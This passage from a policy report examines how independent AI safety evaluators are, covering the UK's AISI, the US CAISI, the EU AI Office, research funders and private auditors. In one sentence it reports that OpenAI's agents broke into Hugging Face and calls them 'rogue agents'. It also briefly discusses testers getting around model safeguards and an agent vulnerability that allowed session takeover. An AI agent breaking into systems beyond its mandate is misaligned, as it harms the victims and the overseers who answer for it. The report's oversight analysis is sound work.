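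AISI's staff also have some bargaining power because many could earn more at a frontier developer. Researchers who accept less money often do so because they can publish, so a minister who suppressed their work could lose the people who make AISI useful. This is an inference from how researchers choose jobs, but it fits Hogarth's warning about reorganisation.

On 30 November 2026, Burnham publicly cited AISI's advice, reading parts of a letter from the institute to the chairs of the Commons committees. The parts he read included AISI's belief that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", which it called highly uncertain, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. Burnham then asked AISI to publish the letter and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, according to 10 Downing Street's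 *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

Publishing the letter let outsiders judge the evidence behind his policy. But he chose when to publish it, and it supported an international campaign he launched that day. There is no sign that he influenced its wording, and its heavy hedging suggests that he didn't. A better test of AISI's freedom would be a result that embarrassed its own ministers, such as a serious flaw in a model the government had just bought for the health service.

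### A request from Washington

The US government has interfered with AISI's access to models more visibly than British ministers have. In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed by Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners.

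Anthropic had not given AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee about Mythos 5.1 in a letter, but added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to any other model.

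In October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest AI models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited talks with the US government, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

A statute could only partly solve this problem. Narayan said in August that he would consider forcing developers to submit models for testing if other methods failed, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. Britain could require developers to have a model tested before selling it there. But it would have little power over a model that a developer offered only to American customers, even if hackers later used that model against British hospitals.

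### What the EU AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office the legal access that AISI lacks. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce the dangers they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

To check a developer's work, the AI Office can first demand documents. If these don't show whether the developer has complied, or if the Office wants to investigate a danger to the EU as a whole, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Office can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and can appoint outside experts to run the tests. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the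 developer to reduce the danger. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn.

The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for refusing access. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

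These powers depend mainly on a developer supplying its model in the EU, and the Act doesn't require the Office to approve a model before release. AISI can get access earlier through voluntary agreements. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos, according to The Indian Express. The EU had no access despite its detailed statute, though this wasn't a fair test of the Act because the Commission's enforcement powers were still months away. The case does show that developers may be quicker to trust a body that can't punish them than one that can fine them.

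### Who directs the AI Office?

The AI Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, not a separate legal person. The Commission set up the Office by its own decision in January 2024 and could split it or merge it with another unit without amending the Act. The Commission would still have the duties the Act imposes, whereas the tasks of CAISI and AISI can disappear along with the office that carries them out.

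EU law protects the AI Office's staff mainly from pressure by people outside the Commission. The treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and the staff rules forbid officials to take instructions from anyone outside their institution. But officials take instructions from their superiors, up to the commissioner responsible for technology. A tester at the Office may ignore a call from the French or US government, but she has few options if her director-general shelves an evaluation after getting the same call.

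The Office also has a conflict of interest, because it both promotes and regulates European AI. Officials who want European companies to catch up have a reason to evaluate them leniently, and those companies can accuse a strict evaluator of undermining the Commission's industrial policy. A minister who oversees both an evaluator and an industrial strategy has the same conflict, but in Brussels it exists inside the evaluator.

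The Act's main counterweight is a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. They may not take instructions from anyone in this work, and they must publicly declare their interests. The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete danger at EU level or belongs under the stricter rules. The alert must identify the developer's contact point and give the facts and reasons behind the suspicion. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs from a developer.

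The panel can only recommend action. Article 90 says that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so it doesn't have to. The article requires the Commission to inform the member states before it acts, but doesn't require anyone to tell the public about the alert. The Commission also appoints the experts, for renewable two-year terms. An expert who wants another term might hesitate to send an alert that would start a dispute with an American company during trade talks. The panel would be much harder to ignore if its experts served a single longer term and each alert had to be published after a few months, without dangerous details.

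### Pressure on Brussels

Member states, companies and the US government have pressed the Commission to regulate AI less strictly. In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in applying the AI Act, and the next month more than 40 European chief executives asked for a two-year delay. Meta refused to sign the code of practice that the Commission had approved as a way for developers to show that they comply with the act, and xAI signed only the part on safety and security. In August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

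The Commission rejected a pause that summer, but in November it proposed to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. It did so partly as a concession and partly out of necessity, since the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. The proposal didn't change when the Commission could begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models.

None of this proves that anyone has changed an evaluation. The pressure is more likely to affect which cases the Commission opens and when it finishes them. If fining an American developer might bring tariffs on European cars, the commissioners have a reason to ask for one more round of talks. They could defend the delay as careful procedure, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether they were right.

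### Could the EU create a separate agency?

The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 would have made the AI Office an independent EU body with its own legal personality. The final law kept the office in the Commission, which already had staff and experience of enforcing digital rules.

EU law also limits how much power a separate agency can have. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice considered a steel industry scheme in which the High Authority, the forerunner of the Commission, had handed financial decisions to outside bodies. The Court allowed an institution to delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use the courts can check against objective criteria. It didn't allow an institution to delegate wide discretion, because the agency would then make policy choices that the treaties had assigned to the institution.

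The Court relaxed this somewhat in 2014. Britain had challenged the EU securities regulator's power to ban short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. The Court upheld the power because the law listed the conditions for using it and required the regulator to consult other bodies first.

An AI agency could therefore probably fine a developer that missed a deadline for handing over documents. It would have a weaker legal basis for banning a model on the grounds that the benefits didn't justify the danger, because that decision involves the kind of broad judgement that *Meroni* reserves for the institutions.

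But *Meroni* is a weak reason to keep the testing inside the Commission, because an agency that only ran tests and published the results would have little of the discretion that worried the Court. The EU already has such a body for food. The European Food Safety Authority assesses additives and pesticides and must publish its scientific opinions, while the Commission and member states decide what to permit. A similar agency for AI could use the Commission's legal access to models and leave fines to the Commission. It would take years to set up, however, and would compete with the AI Office for a small number of specialists.

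### Four other hosts

Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada each put their institute inside an existing organisation. This saved time, and it gave each institute some of its host's strengths and weaknesses.

Japan placed its evaluators in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under the industry ministry. The agency is a separate legal entity with long experience in cybersecurity, but the ministry that oversees it also wants Japanese companies to adopt AI quickly.

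South Korea's institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory. It has a clearer legal basis than most, because the country's AI law, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety institute. But the law lets the science minister run the institute. The laboratory also develops AI, so the institute may sometimes have to evaluate technology that the laboratory built.

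Singapore placed its institute at Nanyang Technological University. Academics expect to publish, and a minister who suppressed their work would attract attention abroad. But the government pays for the centre that hosts the institute, so it can still influence which questions the researchers study. Canada's institute is part of the industry department. Its researcher-led grants go through CIFAR, but this doesn't protect the testing done inside government from political pressure.

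Of these hosts, a university probably offers the most protection against a minister who wants to suppress a finding, and a department the least. The order is reversed for access to secrets and to ministers. Australia has followed Britain's approach of voluntary testing, according to IT Pro. This suggests that governments new to this work value cooperation with developers more than legal independence from ministers.

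### The seven points compared

| Point of control | CAISI (US) | AISI (UK) | EU AI Office | Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute of its own | No statute of its own | AI Act gives the tasks to the Commission | South Korea's AI law provides for an institute; the others rely mainly on their hosts |
| Appointment | Commerce Department, with a White House veto in practice | Government; merit rules for most staff | Commission, under EU staff rules | Mostly the host organisation |
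| Removal | No for-cause protection for the director | No special protection for the director | Commission can reassign the head | Mostly the host's employment rules |
| Money | $10 million a year from Congress, plus a loan | About £66 million a year, with more promised | EU budget, through the Commission | Mainly government |
| Choice of work | Commerce, with growing White House control | Ministers set the scope; staff design the tests | The Office, after consulting member states | Government priorities; Canada also has a researcher-led stream |
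| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary, and open to US pressure | Legal power, backed by fines | Mainly voluntary |
| Publication | Halted in June 2026, reportedly on White House orders | Continues, with no legal duty | No general duty to publish evaluations | No strong legal guarantee |

AISI and CAISI behaved so differently in 2026 mostly because their elected leaders wanted different things. The law can't explain the difference, since both bodies lack a statute, both depend on voluntary access, and elected leaders can redirect both. British ministers needed a respected public evaluator to have a say in a technology that other countries build. The White House could deal with the developers directly, and some of its officials saw CAISI's reports as a security risk. Gilardi and Maggetti similarly found that formal independence was a poor guide to how freely European regulators acted.

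This kind of actual independence can disappear quickly. If Britain acquired a frontier developer of its own, or needed a trade deal that depended on staying quiet, its ministers' interests would change, and no law would require AISI to keep publishing. A statute would matter most then, so the best time to pass one is while ministers still see little reason to suppress a report.

The AI Office's powers will survive a change of commissioner, but they don't oblige the Commission to test a particular model or to publish its findings. If the first qualified alert about a large American model becomes public, it will be better evidence of the Office's independence than the text of the Act.

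## How far do public evaluators and safety researchers depend on the AI companies?

American and British evaluators can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. They also recruit many of their specialists from the developers, who can usually hire them back by paying more. Safety researchers outside the companies have more freedom, because philanthropists give them far more money than the companies do. But much of the new philanthropic money will probably come from people who own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

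### Cars, drugs and aircraft

The US road safety agency can buy a car from a dealer and crash-test it. It shares the data with the public and sets national standards. The Associated Press contrasted this process with the testing of AI. An AI evaluator can also buy access to most models, but only after their release. It then gets the version with all the safeguards switched on, has to use it on the company's computers, and can't stop the company from changing it later. The exceptions are open models, which anyone can download and test without the company's permission.

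The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that makers of toys, drugs and aircraft can't simply certify their own products. It argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by firms they choose. This is slightly overstated, since AISI and CAISI design their own tests. However, both need the developer's permission to run those tests before release.

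Regulators in other industries also depend on companies for knowledge and money. Drug companies run their own clinical trials, and the industries that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates provide nearly half of its budget in fees. But drug companies can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and they have to show the agency the trials that failed. Aviation, like AI, has few manufacturers, and Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners. American regulators let Boeing's own employees do part of the certification of its aircraft, an arrangement that a congressional investigation criticised after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The regulator could still ground every plane, whereas American and British AI evaluators rely on the companies at least as heavily and have no equivalent power over AI models.

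Public evaluators also struggle to compete for staff. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop. In 2025, pay for most federal civil servants was capped at $195,200 a year. Frontier developers have advertised research jobs at two or three times that, plus shares.

### A voluntary test, step by step

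Testing a model before release begins with an agreement, which the developer can refuse to sign. CAISI made its first two agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The government announced the agreements but didn't publish their full terms, so outsiders can't tell what a company has to do after signing.

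The developer can choose which version of a model to hand over, when, and for how long. Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers need these versions because a model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it, and someone who gets around the refusal could then use it to do so. But NIST does not say they always do this, and a company can also withhold a model until it is on sale. Google told Time magazine that it gave AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it in March 2025.

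The testers then look for dangerous abilities and try to defeat the safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen on classified systems. The company has no formal say over the results, but the time it allows affects what they mean. Suppose a skilled team would need ten days on average to find a certain way around the safeguards, and is equally likely to succeed on any day. The chance that it finds the flaw within t days is

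1 − e^(−t/10).

That is 39% for five days and 95% for thirty. Finding nothing in five days is therefore weak evidence that the model is secure, and a company can improve its odds of a clean result by sending testers the model late.

Most of the benefit so far has come from evaluators telling developers what they found. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But the agreements lead only to what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements", so a company can disagree with a finding and release the model anyway.

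Public evaluators publish their findings late, if at all. The American and British institutes published a joint report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, about four weeks after the tested version went on sale, so buyers couldn't have used it at the launch. Companies also describe government tests in their system cards, the documents they release with new models, but they decide what to include. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that nobody outside the companies and the government had seen, but it had published only a handful of detailed reports.

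A company can refuse to sign a testing agreement, limit what it provides, ignore the findings and leave them out of what it publishes. It has reasons to cooperate, because a warning from CAISI before release would harm it less than a scandal afterwards. But those reasons are weakest when a test matters most, such as when the company is rushing to release a model before a competitor does.

### Moving between companies and government

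The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. People who have built a model's safeguards know where those safeguards tend to fail, and few people have learned this outside the AI companies. An evaluator that refused to hire from the companies would avoid many conflicts of interest, but its tests would be much worse.

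People also move from government to the AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded AISI, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. The committee that reviewed former ministers' jobs at the time told him not to lobby the British government on the companies' behalf until two years after he left office.

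A tester may go easy on a company she hopes to join, and research on other agencies gives some support to this worry. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, by Ed deHaan and three colleagues, found that those who later joined law firms had generally been tougher in enforcing the rules, perhaps because winning hard cases showed their skill. AI testers may be more like the lawyers, since finding a flaw that a company's own staff missed would impress an employer. The incentive to be tough is weaker when the results are secret, because then only the company and a few officials know how good the tester is.

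US ethics rules restrict federal employees' ties to former employers more than their moves to future ones. An employee normally can't work on a matter involving a company that employed her in the previous year, unless an ethics official allows it. She also can't work on a matter that affects her own or her spouse's shares, and she must step aside from matters involving a company once she starts discussing a job there. She can generally join a developer a month after testing its model, but she may never represent it to the government on a specific matter she handled herself. Senior officials also can't lobby their old agency for a year after leaving.

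Stricter rules would make recruiting harder in such a small field. Kratsios wants experts to come to CAISI for "tours of duty". Under the one-year rule, an engineer from OpenAI on a two-year tour could not test OpenAI's models for half of that time. If she also had to wait a year before working for any developer she had tested, she would probably not come unless the government paid her during the wait. A better compromise would be to let her explain how a former employer's systems work, have someone else judge the results, and ban her for a year from joining any company whose test she led.

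Even under a strict rule, testers and developers would still know each other. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, admits 4–7% of its applicants. Its graduates make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies and at government institutes, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. A tester may well have trained with the person whose safeguards she is testing. That connection helps her get an honest answer about how the safeguards work, but it also makes her more reluctant to write a harsh report.

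The small number of companies also exposes evaluators to politics. Hindustan Times reported that some officials linked Collin Burns's removal from CAISI to the administration's feud with Anthropic, his former employer. Suppose five developers have trained nearly all the suitable candidates, and each candidate has worked at two of them. If the White House falls out with one developer and distrusts everyone who has worked there, it loses 40% of the candidates. Nobody can predict which developer it will be. A former xAI engineer would have looked well connected in spring 2025 but suspect in June, when President Trump fell out publicly with Elon Musk, xAI's founder.

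A rule barring people from leading CAISI for a year after they leave any frontier developer would reduce this problem. Candidates would know in advance whether they were eligible, and officials could not apply the objection only to companies they disliked.

### AISI's research fund and its company backers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to pay for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It began with about £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, which brought the total to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The UK government announced at the launch that Amazon had offered up to £5 million of computing time.

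More than 800 applicants sought funding from the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shortlisted 101 and gave each a "research sponsor" to help improve the proposal. It then funded 60 projects, about 7% of the original applications. According to AISI's *How to apply*, a panel independent of the sponsors assesses the full proposals, but each funder may also score them by its own criteria. AISI and its partners can also remove applicants who fail background checks, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*.

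A company that belongs to a funding coalition can prefer some proposals to others. This isn't necessarily harmful, since a developer knows which problems its engineers can't solve. But a proposal to study how developers evade their own safety promises might get less support from such a coalition. The coalition could reassure applicants by publishing which funders supported each project.

The guidance doesn't give funders a veto over publication, and applicants are asked how they will share their findings. But funders other than AISI can set their own grant terms, so this protection may vary by project.

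The programme's advisers also have ties that AISI could disclose better. AISI lists Zico Kolter as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, but he also sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the first grants. The advisers' stated job is to guide the programme's direction and research focus, and nothing suggests that either man scored a proposal he had a stake in.

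The grants don't pay AISI's testers, so OpenAI couldn't cut their salaries by withdrawing, but it could embarrass the ministers who had celebrated its arrival. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* quotes a promise of a second round. AISI later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

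### The companies' own funds

The AI Safety Fund is closer to the industry. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, set it up with several philanthropists in October 2023. It started with a little over $10 million. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund at first, with advice from a committee that included experts from AI companies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.

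The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for research on AI and biological weapons, promised that the fund was independent of its funders and that their critics could still win grants. It favoured open publication and required applicants to justify any limits. These were good rules, but they depended partly on Meridian, which announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum then took over the fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (December 2025) reported grants of more than $5 million in total to 11 projects, selected from over 100 proposals through what it described as a rigorous review. The remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

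The winners included Apollo Research and FAR.AI, two non-profits that study dangerous behaviour in AI models. Grants in that round averaged about half a million dollars. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR.AI secured over $30 million from several funders in 2025. An average grant from the fund would have been less than 2% of that, so losing it would hardly threaten the organisation. A two-person team with no other income would have much more reason to avoid offending the fund.

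Companies also support research directly. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, promised British researchers computing time that it valued at $250 million over five years, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). An Anthropic fellowship pays outside researchers for several months while the company's staff mentor them. Fellows aim to publish, but Anthropic picks them and decides how much of its unreleased work they can see.

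The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, could soon become a much more important funder. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads its work on "AI resilience", and in June it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for this work. By November it had not published a list of recipients or a way to apply. Without the list, outsiders can't tell whether it funds people who criticise OpenAI.

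### One very large donor

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August alone it committed $352 million, about 35 times CAISI's regular annual budget from Congress.

Most of this money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who made their fortune from Facebook. Coefficient's staff choose the grants, usually through their own research rather than open competition. Manifund's estimates of 13 funders' giving in 2026 total about $1.85 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient, though the figures are rough and count some money twice. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommended in its main round this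 year. A researcher whom Coefficient turns down therefore has fewer independent alternatives than the number of funders suggests.

Coefficient's funding lets researchers investigate a company without needing that company's money. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two outside groups to investigate, including Redwood Research. Coefficient had given Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Redwood could therefore risk displeasing OpenAI, but it still needed OpenAI to give it access.

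But Coefficient has close ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient and led it for years, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient is also a favourite of Anthropic's executives, who may soon have a lot of money to give away. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees could add about $370 billion to philanthropy. If they gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion, only part of which would go to AI safety.

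TNW argues that spending on outside scrutiny will then rise and fall with the companies' share prices. If the shares lost half their value, the same payout rate would yield $18.5 billion. Foundations can reduce these swings by selling shares early and keeping reserves. A donor who keeps her shares has a harder problem, because research that persuades governments to slow AI development could make her poorer.

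When Coefficient invests in for-profit AI companies, it normally gives the shares to a malaria charity so that it has no financial interest in the policies it promotes. Astralis, a smaller European funder, goes further and accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. It still raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Some public funding also has no company backers. AI Forge, which the American defence research agency DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation, funds university research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work.

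| Source | Who pays | Who selects | Who could limit publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (£27 million) | Governments, charities and companies | AISI's panel; each funder may also score | No general veto, but funders can set their own terms |
| AI Safety Fund (over $10 million) | Four developers and philanthropists | Meridian at first; now the industry's forum | The 2024 call favoured openness |
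| Coefficient Giving (over $1 billion expected in 2026) | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | Its own staff | Depends on the grant |
| OpenAI Foundation (over $130 million planned) | A foundation that owns part of OpenAI | A team led by an OpenAI co-founder | Terms not public |
| Anthropic's fellowship | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic controls what confidential material fellows can use |

### Does the money change the findings?

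In medicine, studies funded by companies often favour the companies' products. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who funded them. Company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Their methods looked as good as those of other studies on most standard checks, so the bias probably arises elsewhere, for example from comparing the product with a weak rival treatment or leaving some results unpublished.

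Erick Turner and colleagues showed in 2008 how much selective publication can distort the evidence. They compared the FDA's records of 74 antidepressant trials with what had appeared in journals. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published as unsuccessful. Turner's team could discover this because the companies had to tell the FDA about every trial. No public body has a similar list of the tests that AI companies run.

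The most extreme numbers come from tobacco. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of research on passive smoking. Of the reviews whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, compared with 13% of the rest.

Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla studied computer scientists at four leading universities and reported in 2021 that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. This shows how common such funding is, but not that it changed anyone's conclusions. There seems to be no comparable count for AI safety research.

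The direction of any bias is also harder to guess than in drug research. A drug company benefits from a finding that its product is safe, but an AI developer may sometimes benefit from a frightening result, because a model that can break into banks' computer systems is a powerful one. Bias in the choice of topics is probably a bigger concern than bias in the results. Research that makes models more obedient also makes them easier to sell, so companies have two reasons to fund it. They have much less reason to pay for a study of whether they should stop building larger models.

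Researchers could begin to measure this at little expense. The Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund have both named the projects they support, so in a few years researchers could check which projects led to published results and whether critical findings went unpublished more often than favorable ones.

### Has the industry captured anyone?

In his theory of capture, George Stigler argued that an industry usually gets the regulation it wants because each company has a lot at stake and can organise easily, while each member of the public has little at stake and doesn't notice. AI fits his description well because it has only a handful of developers and the sums involved are enormous.

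But a theory that makes capture look likely doesn't prove that it has happened. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought scholars diagnosed it too easily and proposed a three-part test. Anyone alleging capture must say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately sought this shift and could plausibly have caused it. They also distinguished strong capture, where the public would be better off without the agency's work, from weak capture, where the work is worse than it should be but still worth having.

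For a public evaluator, the first part is fairly easy to establish. The public needs accurate tests of the most serious dangers, and someone able to act must get the results in time. Evidence for the second part could include easier tests for companies that hire the evaluator's staff, findings that become milder after a company reads the draft, or clean results that a second team can't repeat. Emails or meetings in which a company asked for such changes would help establish the third part.

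No published evidence of this kind exists for CAISI or AISI. The most suspicious pattern is that CAISI published detailed criticism of Chinese models in 2025 and 2026 but little about American ones, which benefited American developers. But CAISI could download DeepSeek's models and publish what it liked, whereas it needed American companies' cooperation to test their models before release. The administration had also told it to assess foreign competitors. The pattern is evidence that CAISI depends on the companies, and political control explains it at least as well as capture does.

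The June executive order on testing comes closer to counting as capture. The cut in early access from 90 days to 30 favoured the industry and came after David Sacks, an industry ally, objected to the draft. It is less clear whether the cut went against the public interest, because 30 days may be enough for a good test and longer delays could hold back models that help defenders repair software. At most, this was weak capture of a White House policy, and CAISI's testers were not involved.

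Carpenter and Moss's test requires deliberate action, so it would miss an evaluator that comes to favor the industry without anyone pushing it. In the same book, James Kwak described how regulators can come to share an industry's views through friendship, respect and a common background. If testers and developers both assume that companies will keep building more powerful models, the testers may never ask whether a model is too dangerous to build at all. Hiring a few experts from outside AI would probably help more than ethics rules.

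### Why does OpenAI want a stronger CAISI?

OpenAI called for CAISI to get more resources and responsibilities a week before news broke that the center had stopped publishing. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, praised CAISI's testing and its relationships with the leading companies, according to Hindustan Times.

There are good public-interest reasons to agree with him. CAISI has found real flaws in OpenAI's products, and its small budget limits how many more it can find. A company that spends a lot on safety also gains when a credible evaluator exposes competitors that don't, and in that case OpenAI's interest matches the public's.

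OpenAI has reasons to want a stronger CAISI beyond preferring it to security officials who might delay a release. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and a single "front door" to the federal government, possibly through a redesigned AI Safety Institute. Three months later, the Commerce Secretary renamed the institute CAISI and made it the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. The administration may have wanted this anyway, so the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the change. Still, the company got part of what it asked for, and a stronger CAISI would make the arrangement more useful to it.

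Both readings are probably correct, and a company with either motive would support a larger budget. The difference would show in OpenAI's response to provisions that burden it. A company that mainly wanted good tests would also accept a legal duty to hand over its models well before release and would let CAISI publish the failures, while one that mainly wanted a friendly office in Washington would oppose the duty.

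## Can private auditors chosen by the companies be independent?

A frontier developer can also hire an outsider to check its work. Six technology companies promised to do this in an accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and a new Illinois law will require it from 2028. But an auditor that a company picks, pays and can replace has a reason to please that company, because a harsh report could lose it next year's contract. Evidence from other industries suggests that private auditors become much more honest when the company they audit loses control over their jobs and income, but AI developers have mostly kept that control.

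### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, many highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the plant hires and pays. The auditors visit three times a year, measure what comes out of the chimneys and drains, and send a report to the regulator.

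Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements, even though the rules looked strict. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the experiment, cost roughly 40,000. The rules required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same plant, and let the regulator disqualify anyone who filed false reports.

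The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. Plants in the new system had to accept an auditor assigned at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

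Near the end of the second year, the researchers also repeated readings at plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors' readings had clustered suspiciously and put 93% of these plants within the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). The repeat readings put 59% of the plants above the limit.

| Particulate readings just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | Old system | New system |
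|---|---|---|
| In the auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| In the repeat readings | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't picked them, so the new system changed how the same auditors behaved and didn't just attract more honest ones.

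About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at those in the old one. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Plants probably cleaned up only if an honest report could bring a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of its actions against plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in less than 10% of its actions against plants that exceeded one by up to 50%.

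Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time. Two years may also be too short to show whether auditors would eventually collude with the people who re-check their work.

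### From hundreds of factories to half a dozen developers

The Gujarat results may not carry over to AI, because there are only about half a dozen frontier developers and not many more organisations able to audit them. Random assignment would still help, because it breaks the link between what an auditor reports and which job it gets next, and that doesn't require hundreds of companies. But auditors and developers would meet repeatedly in such a small market. With four auditors, for example, a developer would have a one in four chance of drawing the same one the next year. Both sides could then trade favours in other ways, such as through consulting contracts, so a ban on other business between them would matter more than it did in Gujarat.

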